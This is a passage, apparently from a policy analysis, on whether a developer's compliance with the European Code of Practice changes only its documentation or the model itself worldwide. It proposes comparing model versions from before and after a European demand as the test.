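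The opposite case, in which a company stays and complies, is also ambiguous. Schwab and colleagues describe two views of what compliance changes. On one view, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just prepare fuller paperwork for Europe, which is cheap compared with training. On the other, the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market costs so much that a company will adopt the European safeguards worldwide. An evaluator could test this by comparing a model's versions from before and after a European demand. If the newer version refused dangerous requests more reliably in every country, and employees cited the demand as the reason in internal messages, the law would have changed the model as well as the paperwork.
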